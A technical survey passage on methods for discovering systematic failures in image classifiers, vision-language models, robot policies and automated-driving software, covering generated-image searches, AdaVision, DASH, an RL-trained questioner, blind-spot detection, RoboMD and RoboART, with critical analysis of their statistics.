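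One method groups an image classifier's errors by the wrong label it predicted and by similarity. Flamingo, a model that describes pictures, writes a few short sentences about each picture, such as that the fly is in focus and sits on a yellow flower. The method combines the sentences that best fit the group into a caption, and Imagen generates new pictures from it. If the classifier's error rate is higher on the new pictures than before, the caption describes a weakness. The method then shortens the caption by testing each sentence on its own and trying to drop adjectives. In the fly example, this leaves "it is on a flower".

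The table shows how often a standard classifier, ResNet-50, gave a particular wrong label:

| True label | Wrong label | Words added to the prompt | Rate without them | Rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Bee | It is on a flower | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish | Chain-link fence | It is in a net | 0.00047% | 1.73% |
| Persian cat | Snow leopard | The background is green | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |

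The flower makes the classifier 497 times as likely to mistake a fly for a bee, but this still happens on fewer than 1% of flies on flowers. None of these three groups would count as an error slice under the 10-point margin in *Domino*. The search also required Imagen to generate about 1.4 million images of flies before the classifier had mislabeled 20 of them as bees.

A run on 36 more pairs of labels, with a looser definition of an error, revealed some larger weaknesses. The classifier labelled 18% of jeeps parked in snow as snowplows, compared with 0.3% of jeeps in general, and 42% of white, fluffy feather boas as Maltese dogs, compared with 4.6% of feather boas in general.

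Imagen's pictures are easier to classify than photographs. The classifier got 16% of ImageNet's test photographs of Persian cats wrong, 8% of the flies and 18% of the crayfish, but fewer than 1% of the generated pictures of each. Imagen seems to generate typical specimens, so a loop that starts from random generated pictures rarely includes the unusual cases where classifiers fail. It can also generate too many of a rare kind. For example, about 9% of its crayfish were blue, though only an estimated 1 in 10,000 real crayfish are.

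The automatic search also missed a description that made the classifier fail more often. When Wiles and colleagues wrote their own, a Persian cat walking in the snow, the classifier mistook the cat for a snow leopard five times as often as it did with the green background that the search had found. Its overall error rate on these cats was 8%, against 0.6% with the green background.

### Searching billions of photographs with a person's help

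*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool for testing vision models on real photographs. A user types a topic such as "stop sign", and CLIP finds matching pictures in LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion web images with captions. The model under test runs on these pictures, and the user marks a few results as passed, failed or off-topic.

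To find more failures, AdaVision picks up to three of the marked pictures, preferring failures, and blends their embeddings into one, q_i. It then mixes this with the embedding of the topic's name, q_t:

$$q = \frac{q_i\,\sin\big(\theta-\lambda\theta\big) + q_t\,\sin\big(\lambda\theta\big)}{\sin\theta}$$

Here θ is the angle between the two embeddings, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The next search favors pictures like the known failures when λ is near 0 and pictures that fit the words when λ is near 1. Small classifiers trained on the user's marks rank likely failures first. If the first results for "stop sign" include two snow-covered signs that the detector missed, later rounds should bring up more of them, and the user can rename the topic "stop sign in snow".

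In a second loop, GPT-3, a language model, suggests topics by completing prompts such as "List some unusual varieties of" a given object. It is also given the earlier topics with high failure rates. The user pursues only the interesting suggestions, so it doesn't matter if most are useless.

Forty people with training in machine learning tested image classifiers, object detectors and captioning models for 15 to 20 minutes per round. They found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a version that searched only by topic name. Twelve found at least two distinct weaknesses with the full tool, against one with the simpler version. For instance, they found that a large classifier, ViT-H/14, often predicts a microwave in images of kitchen countertops, and that Google's commercial detector misses stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow.

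Gao and colleagues also compared their descriptions with Domino's on six ImageNet categories, such as bananas and sandals. For each description they collected 50 new matching photographs and measured how often the model failed:

| Source of the description | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Category name only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino (two ways of writing captions) | 8.6% and 7.3% | 20.4% and 25.5% |
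| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The AdaVision topics came from sessions that tested only ViT-H/14, but they also described weaknesses of ResNet-50. The figures for Domino exclude captions that made no sense or did not mention the category. These were 62% of the captions from one version of Domino and 33% from the other.

Domino, however, had to produce five descriptions per category from very few errors, since ViT-H/14 got only about six of the 50 validation photographs in each category wrong. AdaVision had five billion pictures and a person to judge them. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of more data and human judgment, but it is weak evidence about the quality of Domino's clustering. AdaVision's scores also come from the five topics per category with the most failures, and one of the researchers ran the sessions for two of the six categories.

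LAION-5B covers everyday scenes well but is a poor source of X-rays or satellite images. CLIP's searches also get worse as descriptions become more complex, especially when they involve relationships between several objects.

### Testing a fixed list of attributes

A company may want to be sure it has tested every condition on a list, which open-ended searches cannot guarantee. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) starts from a list of attributes and their values, inserts each combination into a fixed sentence, and uses Stable Diffusion, another image generator, to draw it.

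The prompt needs to name the attributes because a general prompt can produce almost no images of some combinations. When the prompt asked only for "an image of a car", at least one of 100 combinations of colour, background and type of car made up less than 0.01% of the images. When the prompt named the combination, each one made up at least 0.5%, compared with 1% if all were equally common.

To test whether classifiers recognise minivans, they varied the viewpoint, the size and colour of the van, the weather and the background. These give 18,720 combinations, too many to draw cheaply, so they used combinatorial testing. Suppose a test varies the weather (snow or clear), the time (day or night) and the vehicle (car or van). There are eight combinations, but four are enough to include every pair of values:

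- snow, day, car
- snow, night, van
- clear, day, van
- clear, night, car

A failure that occurs only for a car in snow at night stays hidden if nobody tests that combination. Metzen and colleagues covered every set of three values with 1,230 combinations and generated 16 images of each. Those combinations are 6.6% of the total, so the search could easily miss a failure that depends on four or five specific values.

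When shown 1,000 pictures of a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest, the classifier ViT-B/16 labelled 300 of them as snowplows, but changing any single attribute of an ordinary minivan did not make it misclassify the picture. Snowplows are often orange and often appear in snow, and a rear view hides the plough that would distinguish them from minivans. A second test varied age, gender, region and hair in pictures of people. In some subgroups, such as old African men with long hair, one classifier labelled up to 25% of the pictures "ape".

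As with any scenario parameterization, the search can find unexpected combinations but not an attribute that nobody put on the list.

### Objects that are not in the picture

Vision-language models sometimes report an object that is not there. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) search for groups of real pictures that cause this error. For example, they ask a model "Can you see a dam in this image?" and look for pictures without a dam where it answers yes. An object detector with a very low threshold checks that the object is absent.

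One version of the search has a language model write 50 prompts per object that might cause the mistake. The other version starts from the same prompts but adjusts the input C of a picture generator to minimise

$$-\log p_{\text{vlm}}(\text{yes}\mid C) \;-\; \log\left(1 - p_{\text{det}}(\text{object}\mid C)\right)$$

The first term is small when the tested model answers yes, and the second is small when the detector detects no such object. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the detector's confidence is 0.05, the total is 0.16. A generated image of a dam might get 0.99 from the model and 0.9 from the detector, for a total of 2.3, so the second term stops the generator from just drawing a dam.

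The generated pictures serve only as search queries. Augustin and colleagues retrieve the 20 nearest real pictures for each query from a web collection of billions, and keep those that fool the model and pass the detector's check. They then retrieve 50 neighbours of each, remove near-duplicates and check whether the model fails on those too. This removes isolated mistakes, and the remaining groups are blind spots made of real pictures.

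For LLaVA-NeXT with the Vicuna language model, the prompts alone led to four groups for "dam", mostly waterfalls and other water. The optimised pictures led to ten, including cartoon frogs, bare feet and a park bench, which an engineer probably wouldn't think to test. PaliGemma wrongly detected leopards in pictures of beads, possibly because some beads have a leopard pattern, though the beads in these pictures did not.

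Across 380 objects and three models, the search returned more than 19,000 groups containing about 950,000 pictures. Many groups overlap because the total adds up both versions of the search and all three models. For example, waterfalls mistaken for a dam count once for each version.

Some failures also depend on the wording of the question. On average, PaliGemma still answered yes to 72% of its pictures when the question changed, but only to 31% when the wording was close to that used in its training. Some of the pictures also fooled models that were not used in the search, from 11% for Llama 3.2-VL to 60% for a version of Prismatic.

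### Training a model to ask hard questions

Researchers generated tests for language models before they did so for vision models. AdaVision's topic suggestions follow a 2022 tool by Ribeiro and Lundberg in which a language model helps a person write tests for language models. Perez and colleagues (2022) prompted one language model to write, without a person's help, test cases that would elicit toxic or other unwanted output from another. Generated text is as real an input as text a person types, whereas a generated image only resembles a photograph. A person or an automated method still has to judge whether the tested model's response was bad.

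Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, generate questions instead of pictures. RL stands for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. One model, the questioner, sees a photograph and writes two questions about it. The model under test answers them, and a third model, the verifier, decides whether each question is valid and each answer is correct. A valid question must be grammatical, stand alone, require the picture and have one clear answer. Only the questioner learns. The reward for a question is

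$$R = \lambda_1\,(\delta_{\text{emb}} + \delta_{\text{freq}})\,V\,(1-C) \;-\; \lambda_2\,(1-V)$$

V is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, C is 1 if the answer was correct, and the two λs are weights. The questioner's reward is positive only when a valid question gets a wrong answer, and negative when the question is invalid.

The two δ terms keep the failures varied. The first is 1 minus the similarity between the question and the closest earlier question that the model got wrong about the same photograph. The second is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of earlier questions, across all photographs, that began with the same two words. Suppose both weights are 1 and the questioner writes a tenth question that begins "How many", with a similarity of 0.8 to the closest earlier failure on that photograph. Another question has a new opening and a similarity of 0.3. If the model gets both wrong,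 the first question's reward is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and the second's is 0.7 + 1 = 1.7.

The main experiment used 1,000 COCO photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, was both questioner and target, and a separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the results.

| Questioner | Valid questions | Wrong answers to valid questions | Variety of openings | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.7% | 32.2% | 0.30 | 109 |
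| ConMe, an earlier prompting method | 76.6% | 39.9% | 0.30 | 107 |
| Trained with the full reward | 83.4% | 47.6% | 0.53 | 126 |
| Trained on known failures first, then with the full reward | 86.7% | 50.7% | 0.57 | 109 |
| Trained without the diversity terms | 89.7% | 66.7% | 0.16 | 108 |

The last row shows why the diversity terms matter. Without them, the questioner causes the most wrong answers, but it does so by repeating a few kinds of question, so a developer who looked only at the failure rate would choose the worst search.

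The skills come from an automatically built taxonomy. A vision-language model lists the abilities each question requires, a program merges near-duplicates and clusters the rest, and a language model names the clusters and sorts them into broader groups. A skill counts only if more than 20 questions need it. The paper's conclusion reports 16% more failures than the best baseline, but that figure is the difference between 126 and 109 skills. The questioner that was first trained on known failures also covers no more skills than the untrained one.

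Training with this reward also turned up 11 skills that none of the other methods covered, including spotting damage (51% wrong) and working out how connectors join (55%). This shows that the questioner explored more widely, but these skills are not error slices within its own questions, because their average failure rate was about 50%, only slightly above the 47.6% across all its questions.

Larger targets failed less often. An 8-billion-parameter target answered 29% of the same small questioner's valid questions incorrectly, and 39% of a larger questioner's. Reading signs and logos stayed hard for every target, but the error rate on questions about fine differences fell from 58% for the smallest target to 12% for the largest. The set of photographs is fixed, so the method can only generate questions about what they show.

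### Deciding the right answer

Each of these methods needs an oracle to supply the correct label, and only AdaVision has a person judge every image it counts. Wiles et al. and Metzen et al. take the label from the prompt, so if the generator draws something else, they count a correct classification as an error.

Wiles and colleagues checked 2,000 generated pictures and found that 3.95% did not show the requested object and 1.45% did not show even a close relative of it. The generator also systematically drew porcupines incorrectly. The error rates in the search are lower than both percentages. The classifier was wrong on only 0.48% of generated flies, for example, so generator mistakes could explain a good part of that figure.

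Comparing two prompts removes this problem only if the generator is equally reliable on both. Adding words to a prompt can make the generator less reliable. Imagen drew a lemon and no saltshaker when prompted for a saltshaker with a lemon slice on its side. A generator might also draw a bee when prompted for a fly on a flower, since bees are common on flowers.

Metzen and colleagues use two safeguards against badly generated pictures. They rank combinations by the median score over 16 pictures, so a few bad ones have little effect, though the median also understates failures that affect only a minority of good pictures. They also compare classifiers on the same pictures. One classifier labeled 25% of the orange minivans as snowplows and another only 1%, which suggests that most of the pictures did show minivans.

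For *DASH*, people checked 3,800 pictures that had passed the detector. The object was present in 5.2%, and 7.8% were ambiguous, such as a flat surface that might be a dessert table. The same check on 137 supposed false alarms from POPE, a widely used benchmark, found the object in 25.5%. The strict detector also discards some real failures, because it rejects any picture with even a slight resemblance to the object.

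The labels are least certain in the reinforcement-learning system. People agreed with Gemini 80% of the time on whether a question was valid and 75% of the time on whether the answer was wrong. Random disagreement would shrink the gap between methods, but a judge that errs more often on complicated questions would widen it. Training makes the questions more complicated, and it also rewards the questioner for finding questions that the verifier judges wrongly. One question that Jain and colleagues present as a success asks for a traffic light "south-west" of a stop sign, though a photograph rarely shows compass directions.

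### Many versions of one failure

A search that steers towards known failures tends to find more failures of the same kind, as the bandit did with white dogs. AdaVision deliberately searches this way, so Gao and colleagues told users to change topic after 8 to 10 failures. Without such a rule, the number of failures found is a poor measure of the number of blind spots.

Repetition among generated failures can also make a repair look better than it is. Wiles and colleagues collected 9,536 generated pictures that fooled a classifier, retrained it with 80% of them and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the held-out pictures rose from 6% to 88%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by only half a percentage point. But each caption could produce several pictures, and the paper doesn't say whether the 80/20 split kept these together, so versions of the same scene may have been in both the training and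 test sets.

In a stricter test, Gao and colleagues retrained ViT-H/14 on 600 photographs from AdaVision topics and tested it on new ones from Google's image search. Accuracy on the new photographs rose from 76.7% to 90.6%, compared with 82.9% after retraining on 600 ordinary photographs of the same objects.

### From generated pictures to photographs

A classifier can fail on a generated picture because of quirks in the generator, and such a failure would never occur with a photograph. Wiles and colleagues used a standard measure of distance between sets of images to compare their generated failures with ImageNet's test photographs. The distance was about 50, compared with 2.3 for ImageNet's training photographs. The failures also appeared when they repeated the fly and crayfish prompts with two other generators, but all three generators might share the same quirks.

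The direct test is to find photographs that match the description. These are the results for several failures, with Metzen and colleagues responsible for the minivans and Wiles and colleagues for the rest:

| Failure | Generated pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Fly on a flower labelled "bee" | 0.72% | 2 of 30 |
| Crayfish in a net labelled "chain-link fence" | 1.73% | 4 of 30 |
| Flying robin labelled "hummingbird" | 7.4% | 10.3% |
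| Lighthouse on a small island labelled "submarine" | 12.5% | 2.7% |
| Lighter with a flame labelled "candle" | 41.7% | 2.6% |
| White envelope with a red dot labelled "ping-pong ball" | 75% | 0% |
| Orange minivan in snow labelled "snowplow", VGG16 | 25% | 8 of 16 |
| Orange minivan in snow labelled "snowplow", ConvNeXt-B | 1% | 6 of 16 |

Of the 36 pairs in the larger run, only 6 showed the failure in up to 100 photographs each. Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few photographs to reveal the others. That is a reasonable explanation for most of them, since a failure on 1% of pictures will often not appear in 100, but it cannot explain the strongest ones. Nine pairs had failure rates above 10% on generated pictures, and six of those produced no errors on photographs. If the true rate were 12.5%, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 photographs would be about one in 600,000.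 Either the photographs did not match the descriptions, which is plausible for an envelope with a red dot, or the failure occurs only on generated pictures.

The minivans show the opposite problem. ConvNeXt-B almost never failed on the generated pictures, but it mislabelled 6 of the 16 photographs that best matched the description. With so few photographs, the true error rate could be from about 15% to 65%, and finding them by CLIP search and then picking by hand may have favoured unusual vans. Even so, a company that tested this classifier only on generated pictures would have missed the problem.

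## Finding blind spots in learned controllers

A controller is a model whose outputs move something, such as a car or a robot arm, so each output changes what its cameras record next. Engineers call this closed-loop operation. A classifier's labels don't affect its next input, so if it mislabels a minivan as a snowplow, it still receives the same next photograph.

### What changes in closed loop

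Conrad and Schildbach analyse a motorway planner that receives a list of nearby objects every 50 milliseconds, with a prediction of how each will move over the next six seconds. Their specification assumes that the list is complete and the predictions are reliable.

Suppose an automated car is approaching a tow truck at 50 km/h from 100 metres away. It would reach the truck in 7.2 seconds, during which its software updates 144 times, and it can stop within 16 metres by braking hard. If the detector labels the towed car a truck in every update, the automated car still stops, because the planner brakes for trucks too. If the detector misses the towed car in 20 scattered updates, the others are enough to trigger the brakes. But if the software predicts in every update that the towed car will drive off the other way, the automated car crashes into it. In a test on single images, the harmless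 wrong label and the wrong prediction that causes the crash would both have an error rate of 100%.

Systematic errors are especially dangerous here because they repeat. A detector that misses 10% of cars at random will miss the same car ten times in a row about once in ten billion tries. But a towed car looks much the same in every update, so a detector that misses it once will almost certainly miss it again.

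The cause of a failure can also come long before the harm. If a robot arm grips a can slightly off centre, the can may slip five seconds later, and the camera images from just before the drop may look normal. A closed-loop failure is therefore a whole trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions from the start of a run to its end.

Test data are also harder to collect, because the controller's own actions determine which situations it encounters. Recordings of careful human drivers, for example, contain few images from a car that has drifted half a metre out of its lane.

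### Situations that look the same to the agent

In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) extend the search for unknown unknowns to controllers. They argue that the bandit method of Lakkaraju and colleagues is hard to apply to controllers because a controller's inputs depend on its earlier actions, several actions may be acceptable in one situation, and a single mistake can be catastrophic.

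An agent trained by reinforcement learning acquires a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Training usually takes place in a simulator because mistakes there do little harm. Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, adds that on a real road an agent trained this way might mistake an ambulance for a big white car and drive on instead of pulling over.

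More training in the simulator cannot fix this. Retraining the policy on real roads doesn't help much either, because the agent would have to choose one action for two vehicles that it cannot tell apart. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead train a second model to predict where the agent needs help, so that it can ask an oracle before acting. They define an observation o, meaning what the agent can see of a situation, as a blind spot if

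$$\exists\, s \text{ that looks like } o \text{ to the agent, with } A\big(s,\pi(o)\big)=1$$

Here s is the real situation, π(o) is the agent's action, and A is 1 if the oracle finds that action unacceptable. This standard is stricter than a high error rate, since "big white vehicle" is a blind spot even if only one such vehicle in 10,000 is an ambulance.

#### Noisy feedback

The oracle can give two main kinds of feedback. With corrections, the agent drives and the oracle stops it before an unacceptable action. With demonstrations, the oracle drives and the agent compares each action with what it would have done. Demonstrations are probably easier to collect because nobody has to supervise the agent constantly.

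Both kinds of feedback are noisy. The agent may pass nine white vans and one ambulance, and record nine "acceptable" labels and one "unacceptable" label for what it sees as the same situation. The nine "acceptable" labels don't prove the situation is safe, since the one "unacceptable" label is enough to prove a blind spot. With demonstrations, the agent can also record a mismatch when both actions may be fine, such as when the oracle changes lanes where the agent would have slowed down.

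To combine the labels, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which estimates how noisy the labels are without knowing any true answers. It computes the probability that observation i belongs to class j (safe or blind spot) as

$$\hat L_{ij}=\frac{\alpha_j\prod_m \Psi_{jm}^{\,n_{im}}}{\sum_q \alpha_q\prod_m \Psi_{qm}^{\,n_{im}}}$$

where α_j is the share of observations in class j, Ψ_jm is the probability that a member of class j gets label m, and n_im counts the labels of type m that observation i received. The algorithm starts from a rough guess for each observation, estimates α and Ψ from the guesses, uses them to improve the guesses, and repeats until nothing changes.

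Suppose the agent's log covers ten kinds of vehicle approaching from behind, with ten encounters of each kind, all either corrected or approved. Large white vehicles have 4 "unacceptable" labels and large red ones have 2, because some were ambulances and fire engines. The other eight kinds have none. A majority vote would classify all ten kinds as safe.

With corrections, a safe situation never gets an "unacceptable" label, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues set that probability to zero. The algorithm then marks the white and red vehicles as certain blind spots. It estimates that about 21% of kinds of vehicle are blind spots and that a blind spot gets an "unacceptable" label 29% of the time. Each of the other eight kinds has a 0.8% probability of being a blind spot, because a blind spot would be unlikely to produce ten good encounters in a row. By the same estimates, a kind that the agent had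 met only once, without trouble, would have a 16% probability.

With demonstrations, a mismatch only suggests a blind spot. Suppose mismatches occur 60% of the time in blind spots and 10% of the time in safe situations, and a fifth of all observations are blind spots. An observation with three mismatches out of five then has a 91% probability of being a blind spot, while one with a single mismatch out of five has a 6% probability.

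The last step is to train a classifier on these results to predict blind spots in observations the agent has never seen. Because blind spots are rare, the method repeats the known ones in the training data until the two classes are balanced, then sets the threshold so that the classifier flags about as many blind spots as Dawid-Skene estimated. This works only if the missing feature correlates with something the agent can observe, as being an ambulance does with being large and white.

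#### Results in two games

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple video games. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle towards falling fruit. The "real" version adds bad fruit, which the agent should avoid but can't distinguish from good fruit. The oracle was a program trained on the real version. A strict oracle accepted only the best action, and a lenient one rejected only costly mistakes. The table gives the F1 score for predicting blind spots among observations the agent had not yet seen.

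| Feedback in Catcher | Strict oracle | Lenient oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Random situations, oracle judges the agent's action | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Random situations, agent compares actions | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Demonstrations, oracle then judges each mismatch | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Demonstrations, agent compares actions | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Corrections | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Random situations give by far the best results, but nobody can place a real car in random situations. The other forms of feedback score lower because each covers only part of the game. A good player stays away from bad fruit, so demonstrations rarely show what happens near it. Corrections cover the agent's own path, but the oracle stops the agent before it reaches the worst places, so those never get a label.

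Corrections stop the agent, so the states that would have followed go unlabeled. In the 2020 paper's remedy, the agent learns how the game moves from one state to the next and passes each "unacceptable" label on to those later states. In Catcher, this brought its reward close to that of an agent that had collected its labels without being stopped.

The second game is a version of Flappy Bird in which a bird must fly low near copper pipes but can't tell copper from steel. Here the agent consults the oracle whenever its classifier predicts a blind spot.

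| Strategy | Reward, strict oracle | Share of moves with a query | Reward, lenient oracle | Share of moves with a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 12.7 | 100% | 12.7 | 100% |
| Never ask | −318.8 | 0% | −316.2 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, judged | −151.2 | 25% | −373.5 | 5% |
| Demonstrations, compared | −197.8 | 20% | −186.5 | 23% |
| Corrections | −147.2 | 21% | −125.4 | 14% |

With a lenient oracle, corrections recovered 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, while the agent asked on only 14% of moves. The judged demonstrations did worse than never asking, because the agent learned that the start of the game was safe, didn't ask there, and flew high into the copper pipes. A blind-spot detector trained in the wrong region can therefore be worse than having no detector.

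Better detection doesn't always mean a higher reward either. When the Catcher oracle demonstrated acceptable actions instead of perfect ones, the accuracy of Dawid-Skene rose from 48% to 93%. A perfect oracle always agrees with the agent in the half of the game that has no bad fruit, so the algorithm had separated those observations from all the others and labeled many safe ones as blind spots. But the reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7, because the more accurate algorithm underestimated how common blind spots were and the agent asked for help half as often. Ramakrishnan and colleagues write that their models performed better without the assumption of a perfect oracle and a perfectly trained agent. The classifier's F1 score did improve, but the reward with both imperfect was 17.7, well below the original 44.9.

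Catcher and Flappy Bird are small games in which the agent observes three and five numbers, respectively. The oracle is a program, so it doesn't get tired, and the experiments with an imperfect oracle used up to 50,000 labels. A person supervising a real car would also react late, so the agent would have to work out which earlier action each correction was about.

### Grouping failed runs

A million simulated drives may produce thousands of crashes. To learn how many kinds there are, the simplest approach is to describe each run with a few features, such as the speed at impact, the hardest braking and the time between the first error and the crash, and cluster the runs using those features as an embedding. The resulting clusters depend on the choice of features.

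One can instead compare the trajectories directly, but this requires a sensible measure of the distance between them. Suppose three simulated runs end in a crash, and in each the simulator records the gap to the car ahead, in metres, at six moments.

| Run | What happened | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | The car ahead braked | 60, 60, 45, 30, 15, 0 |
| B | The car ahead braked earlier | 60, 45, 30, 15, 0, 0 |
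| C | Another car cut in | 60, 60, 60, 15, 10, 0 |

Adding up the differences moment by moment gives a distance of 60 between A and B but only 35 between A and C, so a clustering algorithm would group the braking run with the cut-in. Dynamic time warping, a standard technique for comparing sequences, can match one moment in one run with several in the other. It gives a distance of 0 between A and B and still 35 between A and C, so the algorithm would group A with B, as an engineer would want. But it can't distinguish causes that lead to the same movement. If the software failed to brake for a towed car in one run and for a motorcycle in another, the gaps could be identical.

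A learned embedding can include what the cameras saw. Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, apply this to robot arms. They run a robot's policy under different conditions, label each run a success or a failure, and train a network that converts a picture and a short description into 512 numbers. One part of its training loss is

$$\sum_{\text{same outcome}} d_{ij}\;+\sum_{\text{different outcome}}\max(0,\;m-d_{ij})$$

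where d_ij is the distance between runs i and j, and m is a margin. The loss pulls failures towards each other and pushes successes at least m away from them.

Nothing in the loss keeps different kinds of failure apart, so it could merge a failure caused by red light with one caused by an unfamiliar object. The written descriptions seem to have prevented this. When Sagar and colleagues compared the similarities between conditions against a perfect separation, the mean squared error was 0.18 with descriptions and 0.62 with pictures alone. The embedding also changed smoothly as they dimmed a red light in steps. Each step moved it further from the embedding of the first run, and the robot went from failing to succeeding.

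### Steering a search towards different failures

RoboMD then trains a second agent to search this embedding for failures. The agent picks a point, the program finds the nearest recorded run, and the agent receives a reward based on how that run ended. The robot doesn't move, so each step is very cheap. If the nearest run was a failure, the reward is

$$\frac{K}{1+\text{distance}}-5N$$

where K is a constant and N counts how many times in a row the agent has made the same choice. (A success gives a small negative reward.) With K = 100 and a distance of 1, a new choice earns 50 and a fourth repetition earns 30, so the agent has a reason to move on. Sagar and colleagues compared three learning algorithms on 21 conditions and kept the one that spread its choices most evenly. Its entropy was 2.88, and the maximum for 21 conditions is 3.04 in natural logarithms.

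The penalty for distance discourages discovery, though, because the agent's reward falls as it moves away from the recorded runs. All it learns about a new point is how the nearest recorded run ended. Sagar and colleagues chose the recorded conditions based on earlier experience of what tends to cause failures.

### Predicted and measured failures of robot arms

RoboMD ranks conditions by how likely they are to cause failure. In one test, Sagar and colleagues gave it 500 pairs of runs, each with a failed run that should rank above a successful one. On three simulated tasks, it was right 80.7% of the time on average. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model from 2024, was right 54.3% of the time after seeing five examples, barely better than guessing. RoboMD had the advantage of training on the robot's own runs.

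A harder test used 21 conditions missing from RoboMD's training data. RoboMD was right on 61%, 68%, 80% and 74% of them for four policies and tasks. If successes and failures were equally common, guessing would be right about half the time, and with only 21 conditions the 61% could easily be luck. On a real robot arm, RoboMD ranked four objects in the correct order, including a piece of bread it had not seen. A random ranking would be correct one time in 24.

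Training a policy further on the failures that RoboMD ranked highest raised its accuracy from 67.9% to 92.8%. Training it on all the known failures raised accuracy only to 85.5% and used seven times as much data.

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, try to predict the actual success rate. Their method, RoboART, needs no simulator and no runs under the new conditions. It has four steps:

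1. The testers name a factor, such as a person standing close to the table.
2. An image editor, Imagen 3, adds it to pictures from the robot's ordinary runs. A vision-language model picks the best of four attempts, or rejects all of them.
3. The program compares each edited picture with ordinary ones in the policy's own embedding, and counts it as an anomaly if its average distance to its nearest neighbours exceeds a threshold.
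4. The predicted success rate is 1 minus the share of anomalies.

The testers set the threshold using the robot's success rate under ordinary conditions. If the robot succeeds 65% of the time and they have 100 ordinary pictures that the policy did not train on, they set the threshold at the 66th smallest distance, so 34 of the pictures count as anomalies. If 90 of 100 pictures with a raised table exceed the threshold, the predicted success rate with a raised table is 10%. The predicted rate under ordinary conditions matches the robot's success rate by construction, but the 34 ordinary pictures counted as anomalies are not guaranteed to come from the runs that fail.

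Majumdar and colleagues tested two policies for picking up objects, each trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations. They chose twelve factors: three colours of light, three colours of table, four distracting objects, a person near the table, and a change in the table's height. They ran each policy at least 20 times under every condition, over 500 runs in all.

| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
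| Correlation between predicted and measured ranking | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average gap between predicted and measured success rate | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Some results were hard to guess in advance. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing nearby made almost no difference. RoboART ranked these two factors correctly.

Majumdar and colleagues describe a gap of under 0.19 as roughly in the range of the noise from 20 runs, which seems generous. With 20 runs, the measured success rate would differ from even a perfect prediction by about 0.09 on average, so noise could explain nearly all of the gap for the first policy but only about half for the second. When they replaced the edited pictures with real ones from the altered conditions, the gaps were 0.20 and 0.21. There were only a fifth as many real pictures, which adds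 noise, but the result still suggests that much of the error comes from treating anomalies as failures rather than from the editing.

RoboART uses only the first picture of each run, so it can't detect a problem that develops later, such as the badly gripped can. It also can't detect a factor that doesn't show in a picture, such as Majumdar and colleagues' example of an object that is heavier than it looks. It would also miss a visible change that the policy's embedding doesn't capture, just as the pet classifier's activations place white dogs among white cats.

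They also collected about an hour of new training data under each of the three conditions where the first policy was predicted to do worst, which were blue light, a different table height and a blue table. After retraining, the policy's success rate rose by a factor of 2 to 7 under those conditions and 2 to 5 under other colours of light and table. They compared the retrained policy only with the original, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right conditions and how much from having more varied data.

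### Looking beyond the parameter list in driving

Simulated tests of an automated car normally stay within its specification. The specification of the planner that Conrad and Schildbach analyse covers temperatures from −20 to 50 °C, road friction from 0.15 to 1.2 and speed limits up to 130 km/h, and excludes pedestrians and bicycles. In *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues note that test generators tend either to spread their tests widely and miss rare failures, or to concentrate on failures and lose variety. They propose a way of sampling parameters that balances variety with finding failures. In their review, Patel and colleagues list dependence on expert knowledge as a challenge for such methods, since somebody has to choose the parameters.

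Another approach is to search for scenarios that are both dangerous and new. The patent *Generating unknown-unsafe scenarios, improving automated vehicles, and computer system* uses "criticality" to mean how likely a scenario is to be unsafe and "novelty" to mean how likely it is to be unknown. A search that rewards both would rank a fairly dangerous scenario unlike any known crash above a very dangerous one that nearly duplicates a known crash.

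However, a program can compute novelty only from the variables it has. Suppose a recording of the towed car enters a database that describes each scene by speed, distance and rain. At 90 km/h, 40 metres and no rain, the recording is almost identical in the database to thousands of ordinary scenes, so its novelty is almost zero. A search that removes near-duplicates would discard it.

#### Real traffic

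Towed cars appear on real roads whether or not anybody has listed them, but they are rare. If a test car has a dangerous encounter with one every million kilometres on average, a test programme of 100,000 km has about a 10% chance of including such an encounter. The patent makes the same objection to test drives and adds that accident databases cover human drivers, whose hazards may differ from those of an automated system.

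Customers' cars cover far more distance. Wang, Storms and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles*, use silent testing, in which the software under test runs in the background without interfering with the vehicle. If 100,000 cars each drove 10,000 km in a year, they would have about 1,000 such encounters with towed cars.

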